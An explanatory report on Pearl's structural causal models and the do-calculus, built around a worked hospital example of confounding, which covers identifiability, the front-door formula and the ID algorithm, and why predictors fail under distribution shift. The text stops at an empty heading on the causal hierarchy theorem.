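# Structural causal models, the do-calculus and generalisation beyond the training distribution

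## Structural causal models: the difference between observing and intervening

A structural causal model (SCM) is a mathematical description of how a system produces its data. It has one equation for each variable, which gives that variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. The equations can be used to predict both what the data will look like when nobody interferes with the system and what will happen when somebody changes part of it. Knowing what the data look like without interference is not, in general, enough to predict the effect of a change. The do-calculus is a set of three rules for working out that effect from data gathered without the change, when that is possible. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced it in the 1990s, along with the modern form of SCMs.

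Epidemiologists, economists and social scientists use SCMs to estimate the effects of drugs and policies. Machine learning researchers are also interested in SCMs because people train systems on data from one set of conditions and use them in another. A difference in conditions amounts to a change in some part of the process that generates the data, and whether a system keeps working depends on which part changed.

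### Learning from a fixed distribution

Take a hospital that wants to predict recovery from its past records. The usual approach treats each record as an independent draw from one fixed probability distribution, the training distribution. Given n patients with features wᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, the developer searches a large family of functions f for the one with the smallest average error,

(1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(wᵢ), yᵢ).

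Ordinary training like this is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). If the loss is squared error and the outcome Y is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, then with enough data the best f is the conditional probability P(Y = 1 | w), the recovery rate among patients with features w.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) attributes most of machine learning's successes to problems where new cases come from the same distribution as the old, sometimes because benchmark designers arranged it that way. For such problems, statistical learning theory guarantees that suitable algorithms converge to the lowest achievable error with enough data. This guarantee no longer holds under a distribution shift, a difference between the distribution a system learned from and the one it meets in use. Performance after such a shift is called out-of-distribution performance.

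Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) say in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* that differences between environments, such as hospitals or regions with their own distributions, almost always break the assumption of identically distributed data. Schölkopf and colleagues mention that socio-economic factors in clinics in Thailand reduced the accuracy of an automatic detector for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. In their simpler example, the number of storks in a European country predicts its human birth rate reasonably well as long as nobody intervenes on the storks, but breeding more storks would not raise the birth rate.

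### A treatment that looks harmful

This report uses one invented example from here on. Half the patients at a hospital have a severe form of an illness (Z = 1) and half have a mild form (Z = 0). Doctors give the treatment (X = 1) mostly to severe cases. The treatment raises the chance of recovery (Y = 1) by ten percentage points in both groups, but severe cases are much less likely to recover, whether treated or not.

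| Patients | Share treated | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (Z = 0) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Severe (Z = 1) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Doctors treat 500 of 1,000 patients. Among the treated, 200 of the 400 severe cases and 90 of the 100 mild ones recover, an overall rate of 0.58. Among the untreated, 40 of the 100 severe cases and 320 of the 400 mild ones recover, an overall rate of 0.72. The treatment helps both kinds of patient, but anyone who compared only the overall rates would conclude that it does harm.

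Severity is a confounder here: a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. Statisticians have known about such reversals for more than a century and call them Simpson's paradox. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, argues that statistics alone cannot resolve them, because no purely statistical test can identify a confounder. One common definition, any variable associated with both treatment and outcome, would wrongly include fever if the drug works by lowering it. Fever would then be a step in the drug's own effect, so comparing only patients with equal fever would hide the benefit. An analyst needs to know the causal relationships among the variables to see that the comparison should adjust for severity but not for fever.

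### Equations, noise and the causal graph

An SCM is a way of writing that knowledge down. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a package of four things: a set of noise variables U, whose values come from outside the model; a set V of variables inside it; a function for each member of V, which computes its value from some of the other variables and some of the noise; and a probability distribution over the noise. For the hospital the functions could be these:

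- Z ← 1 if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise 0
- X ← 1 if U₂ < 0.2 + 0.6Z, otherwise 0
- Y ← 1 if U₃ < 0.8 + 0.1X − 0.4Z, otherwise 0

The three noise terms are independent of one another and uniform between 0 and 1. Setting Z = 1 and X = 1 in the last line gives a recovery probability of 0.5, as in the table. U₃ stands for everything else that affects recovery, such as age, constitution or luck. Pearl insists that such terms are real features of the world, unlike regression residuals, which are produced by the analysis.

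The arrow ← marks an assignment, which cannot be reversed as an equation can. If a disease of severity x produces a symptom of strength y = βx + u, the equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as though the symptom produced the disease.

Each function is a mechanism. The important assumption is that mechanisms are autonomous, so changing one leaves the others as they were. If the doctors adopt a new prescribing rule, the function for X changes, but patients' bodies respond to the drug as before.

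The causal graph of an SCM has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. The direct causes of a variable are called its causal parents, and the graph cannot contain cycles. Pearl points out that the strong assumptions lie in the missing arrows. Including an arrow from X to Y allows for an effect of any size, whereas omitting the arrow from Y to X rules out any influence of recovery on treatment. Analysts draw a dashed double-headed arrow between two variables when an unrecorded common cause links their noise terms, so omitting this arrow assumes that there is no such cause.

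If the noise terms are independent, the distribution of the data splits into one factor per mechanism, each variable given its parents:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ).

For the hospital, this is P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z). The factor P(x | z) describes the doctors' habits, and P(y | x, z) describes the course of the illness.

### Reading independence off the graph

The graph also determines which variables must be independent once others are known, and the test for this is called d-separation. A path is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point. To apply the test, we examine the variables between the two ends of a path.

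In a chain, such as treatment → fever → recovery, treatment and recovery are associated, but the association along this path vanishes among patients with the same fever. In a fork, such as treatment ← severity → recovery, the association that severity creates also vanishes among patients with the same severity. In a collider, where two arrows meet, conditioning on the common effect makes two unrelated causes dependent. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and truthfully reports that at least one landed tails. The coins are independent, but given the report, the first is tails with probability 2/3, and if the second is heads, the first is certainly tails. Similarly, if a hospital admits people with either of two unrelated diseases, the diseases will be negatively correlated among its patients, a pattern called Berkson's paradox.

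A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider where neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them. They are then independent given S in every distribution that a model with this graph and independent noise can generate, whatever the model's functions are.

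Two paths connect treatment and recovery in the hospital, X → Y and X ← Z → Y. Conditioning on severity blocks the second and leaves the first, so comparing patients within each row of the table gives the treatment's real effect. The test also lets us check a graph against data. Someone who believed the treatment had no effect would delete the arrow X → Y, and the smaller graph implies that treated and untreated patients of equal severity recover equally often. The records refute this, with recovery rates of 0.9 against 0.8 at one level of severity and 0.5 against 0.4 at the other. According to Pearl, nearly all the statistical tests that can refute such a model without an experiment are of this kind. They test a graph's assumptions jointly, and many of those assumptions cannot be tested from records at all.

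### What do(x) means

An intervention, do(X = x), replaces the mechanism of X with the fixed value x and leaves every other mechanism and the noise unchanged. In the hospital example, do(X = 1) replaces the line for X with X ← 1, so everybody gets the treatment. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y in the altered model, whereas P(y | x) is the frequency of y among cases in the original model where X happened to equal x.

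Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two dice, where X is the sum of the throws and Y their difference. An observer who learns that the sum is 2 knows that the difference is 0, since both dice must show 1. If the observer instead announces a sum of 2 regardless of the throw, which is the intervention do(X = 2), the chance of a difference of 0 remains 1/6.

Since an intervention removes one mechanism and keeps the rest, its effect on the distribution is to remove one factor from the product. This is the truncated factorisation:

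P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over every variable except X,

for values v that agree with X = x; all others have probability zero. In the hospital the factor P(x | z) drops out, leaving P(z, y | do(x)) = P(z) P(y | x, z), and adding up over severity gives

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70,

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60.

So treating everyone would bring recovery to 0.70, and treating no one would bring it to 0.60. In the records, the recovery rate among treated patients is 0.58 = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5. This observed rate and the 0.70 under intervention are both weighted averages of 0.9 and 0.5, but the weights for the observed rate come from the mix of mild and severe cases among the treated, while those for the intervention come from the mix in the whole hospital.

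Confounding can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial. In a model from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and in that population only people with a natural resistance to the disease being treated develop high blood pressure. In the records, the probability of survival is 0.74 with the drug and 0.32 without it. Under intervention, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.40, so a health official who relied on the records and gave everyone the drug would cause deaths.

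The hospital calculation used P(z) and P(y | x, z), which can be estimated only if the records include severity. When the data lack an important variable, the effect may or may not be identifiable. An effect is identifiable if it can be computed from the available data and the assumed graph, whatever the unknown mechanisms are. The rules of the do-calculus are used to find a formula for the effect that doesn't contain do, when one exists.

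Real changes seldom fix a variable at one value. A new guideline might lead doctors to treat 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. This is a soft intervention, which replaces the mechanism P(x | z) with another, P′(x | z), so the product becomes P(z) P′(x | z) P(y | x, z). *PerturbPFN* (2026), a paper on predicting how drugs perturb cells, uses soft interventions that shift a mechanism but keep its dependence on the parents, whereas hard interventions cut that dependence. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) defines an intervention as a change to a variable's conditional distribution and calls it hard whenever the variable loses all its parents, even if its new value is random. Here, "hard" means that the intervention fixes the variable at one value.

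All of this depends on being able to change one mechanism without changing the others. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, reports the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's objection that a policy may change many other things in the system, some of them unforeseen. He replies that whoever poses the question must describe the whole intervention. If a drive to treat more patients also overworks the nurses, the right query changes two mechanisms. This answer keeps the mathematics valid, but the practical difficulty remains because someone must first know that the nurses will be overworked.

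### The same predictor in a second hospital

Suppose a second hospital, with the same illness and the same mix of patients, assigns treatment by coin flip. In the model this is a soft intervention that replaces P(x | z) with 0.5 and changes nothing else. Severity no longer influences treatment, which removes the path X ← Z → Y. The recovery rate is 0.70 among treated patients and 0.60 among untreated patients, the same as under do(X = 1) and do(X = 0). Randomised trials work because random assignment makes P(y | x) equal to P(y | do(x)).

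Suppose a developer uses ERM on the first hospital's records to train a predictor whose only input is treatment. The predictor learns P(Y | X), so it forecasts 0.58 for treated patients and 0.72 for untreated ones. At the second hospital both forecasts are wrong and in the wrong order, and the mean squared error rises from 0.223 to 0.239. Ignoring treatment and forecasting 0.65 for every patient would give an error of 0.228 at either hospital, so using treatment as an input reduces error slightly at the first hospital but increases it at the second. More records from the first hospital would not help, because they would only make the estimate of P(Y | X) at that hospital more precise.

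A predictor with treatment and severity as inputs learns P(Y | X, Z), the four recovery rates in the table. Those rates belong to the mechanism of Y, which the two hospitals share, so they stay correct at the second hospital. Both kinds of predictor can do well in training, but only one whose learned quantity does not depend on the mechanism that changed will stay accurate after the move. This is the basic reason causal structure matters for generalisation. If the second hospital also had better nursing, the mechanism of Y would differ too, and even the predictor with both inputs would go wrong.

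*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) notes that predictive performance can degrade even within a single population when treatment policy changes over time. Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, recount a well-known case in which Caruana and colleagues modelled the risk of death among pneumonia patients to show which of them a hospital could safely send home. The model gave asthmatics a lower risk than other patients. Caruana's team traced this to an existing policy of admitting asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they received more aggressive treatment. The prediction described the records accurately, but if doctors had used it to decide who could go home, they might have withdrawn the treatment that lowered asthmatics' risk.

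Schulam and Saria measured the dependence in a simulation. They generated 24-hour records of a health marker for patients under three treatment policies, A, B and C, and fitted two models of the same form to each set of records. The baseline model predicted the marker's future values as recorded, including the effects of any later treatment. The other predicted what would happen without further treatment. They then used each model to score the same test patients for risk on a scale from 0 to 1.

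Replacing policy A with policy B in the training data changed the baseline's scores by 0.083 on average and the other model's by 0.001. The baseline also became worse at ranking patients. Its AUC, the probability of placing a patient at risk above one who is not, fell from 0.853 to 0.832, while the other model's stayed at 0.872. Policy C violated the method's assumptions, chiefly that no unrecorded factor both affects the choice of treatment and predicts the outcome. Under policy C, the other model's scores changed by 0.128, and its ranking of patients agreed with the one learned under policy A even less than the baseline's did. The better training objective therefore helped only where the records contained the confounders, and Schulam and Saria stress that it is impossible to tell from the data whether they do.

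### Counterfactuals

There are three levels of causal question. The first is about what we observe, and the second is about what would happen to a population, or to the next patient, if we intervened. The third is about what would have happened in a case that is already over, such as whether a particular patient would have recovered with the treatment. Answering these counterfactual questions requires the structural equations themselves.

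Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a three-step procedure for computing counterfactuals. Abduction uses the observed data to update the distribution of the noise. Action replaces the mechanism of X with the hypothetical value. Prediction computes Y in the altered model with the updated noise. Suppose Y = 2X + U, and in one case X was 1 and Y was 3. Abduction gives U = 3 − 2 = 1, action sets X to 0, and prediction gives Y = 0 + 1 = 1, so Y would have been 1 had X been 0. If U averages zero in the population, the average of Y under do(X = 0) is 0. The counterfactual answer differs because it uses the value of U inferred for this particular case.

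Often the evidence only narrows the range of possible noise values. For example, if a patient with a severe case at the first hospital went untreated and did not recover, the equations above imply that U₃ was at least 0.4. With treatment, the patient would have recovered if U₃ was below 0.5, which has a probability of 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, given what happened. For a severe case about which nothing else is known, treatment gives a recovery probability of 0.5. The figure of 0.17 depends on the exact form of the equation for Y, and other equations with the same recovery rates would give other answers.

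In the blood-pressure example of Bareinboim and colleagues, the same procedure shows that only 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug. Of the untreated patients who lived, about 11% would have survived with it. The doctors had chosen well, even though giving the drug to everyone would be disastrous.

Pearl uses the Kennedy assassination to distinguish this kind of reasoning from ordinary updating on evidence. Most people accept that if Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did, but few accept that if Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have. To judge the first claim, we take Kennedy's death as given and infer who was responsible. To judge the second, we imagine history rerun with one mechanism altered, and Kennedy may or may not die.

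### Where the framework came from

In the 1920s, the geneticist Sewall Wright combined linear equations with diagrams of arrows and derived rules for computing correlations from the strengths of the arrows. The economist Trygve Haavelmo added the idea of intervention in 1943. He asked what would happen if a government adjusted its spending to hold national income at a chosen level, and answered by modifying the equation for income while keeping the equations for consumption and investment. In 1960, Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed "wiping out" the equation altogether. Pearl, quoted by Bareinboim and colleagues, credits the later step to graphs to a slide in a 1991 lecture by the philosopher Peter Spirtes, which showed how a causal diagram changes when somebody manipulates a variable.

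The distinction was still causing disagreement in 1992, when, according to Pearl, the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth disputed the meaning of the coefficient a in a structural equation y = ax + u. Goldberger took ax to be the expected value of Y if somebody fixed x. Wermuth objected that the coefficient could not have that meaning, because ax is not the average of Y among cases where X equals x. In do-notation, Goldberger was talking about E(Y | do(x)) and Wermuth about E(Y | x), and Pearl thinks both were right.

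Many statisticians approach the same problems through the potential-outcomes framework of Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. The framework starts by assuming that each patient u has an outcome Yₓ(u) for every possible treatment x, although the records can show only one of these outcomes. An SCM derives Yₓ(u) as the solution for Y after the intervention do(X = x), with the noise held at the patient's own values. Some assumptions of the potential-outcomes framework then become theorems, for example that a patient who chose the treatment and recovered would also have recovered had a doctor assigned it.

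Pearl holds that potential outcomes and SCMs are logically equivalent and differ in how a researcher writes down assumptions. For the hospital, a user of potential outcomes would state that Y₀ and Y₁ are independent of X given Z (no unmeasured confounders). A user of SCMs would draw the three arrows and derive that statement from the graph. Pearl considers the potential-outcomes approach much harder to get right with more than a few variables. He is not a neutral judge, however, and Schulam and Saria used potential outcomes in their work on treatment policies without apparent trouble.

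## The three rules of the do-calculus

The hospital could compute the effect of its treatment because it had recorded severity. The do-calculus sometimes lets an analyst compute an effect even when such a variable was not recorded. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) introduced its three rules. An analyst can use them to rewrite an expression such as P(y | do(x)) step by step, using only the causal graph and ordinary probability, until it no longer contains a do-operator.

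### The rules and their altered graphs

Let Y, A, B and C be disjoint sets of variables. Y is the outcome, A contains the variables we fix by intervention throughout, B contains the variables whose status the rule changes, and C contains any other variables we have observed. A and C may be empty. Pearl writes A, B and C as X, Z and W. Each rule applies if A and C together d-separate Y from B in the graph that remains after we remove certain arrows.

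- Rule 1, adding or dropping an observation: P(y | do(a), b, c) = P(y | do(a), c), if the test succeeds without the arrows into A.
- Rule 2, exchanging an intervention for an observation: P(y | do(a), do(b), c) = P(y | do(a), b, c), if the test succeeds without the arrows into A and the arrows out of B.
- Rule 3, adding or dropping an intervention: P(y | do(a), do(b), c) = P(y | do(a), c), if the test succeeds without the arrows into A and the arrows into B. Here we keep the arrows into any member of B that is an ancestor of something in C once the arrows into A are gone.

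Rule 1 applies when B carries no further information about Y. Rule 2 applies when Y has the same distribution whether B is observed to equal b or is set to b. Rule 3 applies when setting B has no effect on Y.

Rule 1 is d-separation applied to the altered model. An intervention on A deletes the mechanisms of A and the arrows into A, but the remaining noise terms are as independent as before, so the altered model is an ordinary SCM with a smaller graph.

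Suppose a letter recommending a treatment (W) affects whether a patient is treated (X), which in turn affects recovery (Y), giving the chain W → X → Y. Under do(x) the arrow from W to X disappears and nothing connects the letter to recovery, so rule 1 gives P(y | do(x), w) = P(y | do(x)). The same holds for observation, P(y | x, w) = P(y | x), because conditioning on X blocks the path. If unrecorded severity also affects both treatment and recovery, however, X is a collider between the letter and severity. A treated patient who never received the letter probably had some other reason for treatment, such as a severe illness, so the letter predicts recovery among treated patients in the records. Rule 1 still applies, because do(x) removes the arrows into X and leaves the letter unconnected to recovery.

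### Interventions as switches

To prove rules 2 and 3, Pearl adds a new variable F to the graph for each variable B that we might intervene on, with an arrow F → B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The do-calculus*, F can take any value B can, plus "off". When F is off, B follows its usual mechanism. When F has the value b, so does B, regardless of its other causes. Intervening on B now amounts to observing the value of F, so we can use d-separation to determine whether it matters to Y.

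Rule 2 requires that F carry no information about Y once we know B. Every path from F begins F → B. If it continues along an arrow out of B, B is the middle of a chain and knowing B blocks the path. If it continues along an arrow into B, as in F → B ← severity → Y, B is a collider and knowing B opens the path. So F can be connected to Y only through back-door paths from B to Y, which start with an arrow into B. Removing the arrows out of B leaves only these paths between B and Y, and the test checks whether A and C block them.

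Rule 3 requires that F carry no information about Y when we do not know B. Paths on which B is a collider are then blocked, so we remove the arrows into B before testing. The rule keeps these arrows if C includes an effect of B, because observing an effect of a collider also opens the path. Suppose a useless treatment goes mostly to severe cases, and most treated patients receive a pharmacy bill. In the records, patients with a bill recover less often than others because they are mostly severe cases. If a manager orders the treatment for everyone, having a bill no longer indicates severity, and patients with a bill recover as often as patients in the hospital overall. The intervention changes P(recovery | bill) even though the treatment has no effect on recovery, so dropping the intervention from the expression would be a mistake. The test correctly fails when we keep the arrow from severity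 into treatment.

### Deriving the adjustment formula

The hospital's graph has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y, where Z is severity. The derivation takes three steps:

1. P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)), by ordinary probability.
2. P(z | do(x)) = P(z), by rule 3. Without the arrow into X, the only path between X and Z is X → Y ← Z, and the collider Y blocks it. Treating patients does not change how ill they were beforehand.
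3. P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z), by rule 2. Without the arrow out of X, the only path between X and Y is X ← Z → Y, and Z blocks it.

Substituting the second and third lines into the first gives the adjustment formula,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z),

which is the calculation that gave 0.70 with treatment and 0.60 without. The same derivation works for any set of variables that meets Pearl's back-door criterion: the set contains no descendant of X, and it blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Several sets often qualify, so an investigator can choose the one that is cheapest to measure.

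### The front-door formula

Now suppose the hospital never recorded severity. No recorded variable blocks the path from treatment through severity to recovery, so adjustment is impossible. Suppose also that the treatment works only by breaking the patient's fever (M = 1), and that severity does not directly affect whether the fever breaks. The graph is X → M → Y, with a double-headed arrow between X and Y for the hidden common cause.

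1. P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(y | do(x), m) P(m | do(x)), by ordinary probability.
2. P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x), by rule 2. Without the arrow from X to M, the only path between them runs through the collider Y.
3. P(y | do(x), m) = P(y | do(x), do(m)), by rule 2 in reverse. Without the arrows into X and out of M, nothing connects M to Y.
4. P(y | do(x), do(m)) = P(y | do(m)), by rule 3. Without the arrows into M and X, nothing connects X to Y.
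5. P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | do(m), x′) P(x′ | do(m)), by ordinary probability.
6. P(x′ | do(m)) = P(x′), by rule 3. Without the arrow into M, the only path between M and X runs through the collider Y.
7. P(y | do(m), x′) = P(y | m, x′), by rule 2. Without the arrow out of M, the only path from M to Y goes back through X, and X blocks it.

Putting the lines together gives the front-door formula,

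P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′).

Line 3 adds a do because no rule removes do(x) from P(y | do(x), m) directly. The inner sum adjusts for treatment to give the effect of fever on recovery, so x′ runs over both treated and untreated patients.

Suppose the fever breaks in 80% of treated patients and 30% of untreated ones, and choose the effect of fever so that the hospital's original table still holds. Among treated patients, the recovery rate is then 0.62 if the fever broke and 0.42 if it did not. Among untreated patients, the rates are 0.86 and 0.66. Half the patients are treated, so the inner sum is 0.74 for a broken fever and 0.54 for a persistent one. The formula gives the correct effects without any record of severity: 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.70 with treatment and 0.3 × 0.74 + 0.7 × 0.54 = 0.60 without.

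In Pearl's example, X is smoking, M is tar in the lungs and Y is lung cancer, with a hidden genotype that might cause both the cancer and a craving for nicotine. In the discussion printed with Pearl's paper, the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth wrote that situations where one could assume such a graph with any confidence "seem likely to be exceptional". Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin pointed out that smokers may be more likely to live in cities and to breathe in tar from polluted air, which would give smoking and tar a common cause. Pearl answered that the graph explicitly assumes there is no such common cause, because it has no double-headed arrow between X and M.

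If the assumption is false, the front-door formula can give the wrong answer. Suppose the treatment does nothing, 80% of mild cases and 30% of severe ones lose their fever anyway, and recovery rates are 0.8 for mild cases and 0.4 for severe ones. The true recovery rate is 0.60 whether the hospital treats everyone or no one. The front-door formula would give 0.58 with treatment and 0.62 without, so a useless treatment would appear harmful. No independence test on the three recorded variables could reveal the mistake, because the front-door graph implies no independence among them.

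### Completeness

Pearl did not know in 1995 whether the three rules were enough to derive every identifiable effect. In 2006, Huang and Valtorta, in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, and Shpitser and Pearl, in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, independently proved that they are. If an effect is identifiable from the joint distribution of the recorded variables, some finite sequence of the rules and ordinary probability steps leads to a formula without do. Shpitser and Pearl extended the result to effects within subgroups, P(y | do(x), z), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*. Huang and Valtorta also found that rule 1 is redundant, because whenever it applies, an analyst can use rule 2 to turn the observation into an intervention and then rule 3 to drop the intervention.

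If the rules cannot remove do, therefore, no other method can identify the effect from the same graph and data. For every unidentifiable effect, there are two SCMs that share the graph and produce the same data but give different values for the effect. In the hospital example without records of severity or fever, the recorded recovery rates could come from the original model, in which the treatment helps, or from a model in which severity has no effect and the treatment lowers recovery from 0.72 to 0.58. The graph permits both models.

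Further assumptions can make an unidentifiable effect identifiable. In many clinical trials, investigators assign treatment at random but some patients do not comply, and hidden factors affect both compliance and recovery. The effect of taking the treatment is then unidentifiable, although the data put bounds on it. If the investigator also assumes that recovery Y depends linearly on the treatment taken X, so that Y = bX + U, the coefficient b is identifiable and equals the slope of Y on the random assignment divided by the slope of X on the assignment.

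Experiments on other variables can also help identify an effect. Pearl considers an investigator who wants to know the effect of cholesterol on heart disease and can randomise diet but cannot set cholesterol directly. The rules let the investigator replace do(cholesterol) with do(diet) if diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol and the effect of cholesterol is identifiable once diet is randomised. Researchers use similar derivations to apply results from one population to another.

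Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, wrote that the completeness proofs and their accompanying algorithms had settled the problem of identification without assumptions about the form of the mechanisms. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, confirm that the do-calculus is complete when the data are the full joint distribution of the recorded variables, and for some combinations of experiments. But they also prove that it is incomplete when the data are an arbitrary collection of partial distributions, as when separate surveys record different pairs of variables.

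The counterexample by Kivva and colleagues uses the graph W ← X ↔ Z → T and involves no intervention. The data cover the pairs (X, Z), (X, T) and (Z, W), and the task is to find the joint distribution of W and T. In one simple family of models, the correlation of W with T equals the correlation of X with T times that of Z with W, divided by that of X with Z. If X and Z are uncorrelated, this formula becomes 0/0, although the correct answer is zero. Solving a set of linear equations gives the right answer in every case. The do-calculus and ordinary probability steps use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and Kivva and colleagues prove that no single formula built from these operations works for every model.

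### The ID algorithm and the hedge

The rules do not tell an analyst which one to apply next. The ID algorithm, which Shpitser and Pearl simplified from earlier work by Jin Tian, makes the search mechanical. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, gives a modern version. It takes the question and the graph of the recorded variables, and proceeds as follows:

1. Keep Y and every variable that influences Y along a path avoiding X. In the front-door graph these are M and Y.
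2. Divide them into districts, groups whose members double-headed arrows connect. M and Y form separate districts. The effect is a sum of products with one factor per district, here P(m | do(x)) and P(y | do(m)).
3. Compute each factor by starting from the recorded distribution and "fixing" the variables outside the district one at a time. To fix a variable, divide the distribution by that variable's probability given everything not downstream of it, and delete the arrows into it.

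The algorithm can fix a variable only if no other variable is both downstream of it and connected to it by a chain of double-headed arrows. In the front-door graph, X can't be fixed at first because Y is both. For the factor of M, the algorithm fixes Y first, which deletes the double-headed arrow, and then X. For the factor of Y, it fixes M first, which leaves nothing downstream of X, and then X. Fixing only deletes arrows, so a fixable variable stays fixable. The algorithm therefore never has to backtrack, and its running time grows as a low power of the size of the graph.

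If the algorithm fails, the effect is unidentifiable and the graph contains a pattern called a hedge. A hedge consists of two groups of variables, one inside the other. Double-headed arrows connect the members of each group. Both groups have the same roots, meaning variables to which arrows lead from all the other members, and the roots influence Y along paths that avoid X. Only the larger group includes variables from X. The simplest hedge is the "bow", in which X affects Y and shares a hidden cause with it. Here the larger group is {X, Y} and the smaller is {Y}. Pearl had already shown that the effect of X on Y is unidentifiable whenever X shares a hidden cause with one of its direct effects and that direct effect influences Y.

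Shpitser's paper corrects a claim in the 2006 work that an effect is identifiable only if there is no hedge for any subset of the treatments and outcomes. He gives a graph where the effect of fixing two variables together is identifiable but the effect of fixing one of them alone is not. The algorithm and the completeness proof are still correct.

Hedges can also guide data collection. Väänänen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What Should We Measure Next?*, look for single arrows in a graph where an additional measurement would make an effect identifiable. In the bow, an investigator could measure the common causes and adjust for them, or measure what the treatment works through and use the front-door formula. In the paper's experiments, quick graphical tests found a suitable arrow in more than 99.9% of the cases that had one. A single measurement of this kind is not enough if X has two direct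 effects that both lead to Y and shares a hidden cause with each. The method assumes that the new variable shares no hidden cause with any other variable, which an investigator would have to justify separately.

### When the graph is uncertain

Pearl's 1995 paper acknowledges that, besides relying on untested assumptions in the graph, its analysis treats the sample as so large that random variation does not matter. Getting from a do-calculus formula to an estimate with a margin of error therefore takes further statistical work. The theory also assumes that every combination of recorded values has some chance of occurring. If doctors never treated mild cases, the records would contain no recovery rate for treated mild patients, however many years they covered.

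Some methods do not require the complete causal graph. Data alone usually fit several graphs, so Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Jarvisalo (2015) combine a search for those graphs with the do-calculus to identify effects for the whole class. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes their work, and an earlier calculus by Zhang (2008), as weaker versions of the do-calculus that use only the causal structure an analyst can reliably infer from the data. With these methods, an effect may be identifiable in the true graph but remain undetermined because other graphs that fit the data give different answers.

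Several statisticians who commented on Pearl's paper thought investigators would rarely know the graph. James Robins called the rules "remarkable and path-breaking" but warned that decisions about which arrows to omit often rest on shaky beliefs. David Freedman agreed that Pearl had stated the assumptions clearly, and said the next step had to be testing them.

Paul Rosenbaum gave an example from the Coronary Drug Project, a randomised trial of the drug clofibrate. Among patients assigned to the drug, 15% of those who took it reliably died within five years, against 25% of those who did not. Rosenbaum drew the graph assignment → amount taken → survival. An analyst using this graph would conclude that clofibrate saves lives. However, the placebo group showed almost the same pattern, with 15% against 28%, and total mortality was similar in the drug and placebo groups. Pearl replied that Rosenbaum's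 graph was wrong because it omitted hidden factors that affect both compliance and survival. When these are included, the effect of taking the drug is not identifiable. He added that Rosenbaum's graph implies an independence that is inconsistent with the reported data. The error could therefore be detected from the data in this case, but the fever example shows that a wrong graph cannot always be detected this way.

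Pearl's more general reply was that any causal conclusion from observational data depends on causal assumptions, and that a graph makes them explicit, so others can dispute them. Scientists also don't have to test every assumption again in each study. After a randomised trial found no evidence that vitamin C prolongs the lives of cancer patients, later investigators could leave out the arrow from vitamin C to survival. In his later paper on Haavelmo, Pearl argued that even a misspecified model can be useful to policymakers if each conclusion is presented with the assumptions behind it. These are good answers to the charge that graphs hide assumptions, but they largely fail to meet Freedman's demand for testing. The completeness theorem guarantees that the calculus will find a correct formula for a given graph if one exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the graph is right.

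## What observational data cannot determine

The do-calculus needs a causal graph. Observational data, meaning records of a system in which nobody intervened, are not enough on their own to determine the graph or the causal effects in general. Two systems can produce identical records and still respond differently to an intervention.

### One coin, two models

Let U be the unrecorded result of a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and let X = U. Suppose Y = X in model A and Y = U in model B. In both models, X and Y are both 0 in half the records and both 1 in the other half. If somebody sets X to 1, Y is always 1 in model A but is 1 only half the time in model B, where it still equals U.

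The do-calculus gives the correct answer for each model once the graph is given, but the records do not determine which graph to use. In model A the graph is X → Y, so rule 2 gives P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1. In model B a hidden common cause links X and Y but there is no arrow from X to Y, so rule 3 gives P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(Y = 1) = 1/2.

More records would not help distinguish the two models, because any sequence of n records that one model can produce has probability 1/2ⁿ under both. A larger neural network would not help either, because it would receive the same records in both cases and give the same forecast for Y after do(X = 1). The correct probabilities are 1 and 0.5, so any single forecast is off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

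### The causal hierarchy theorem

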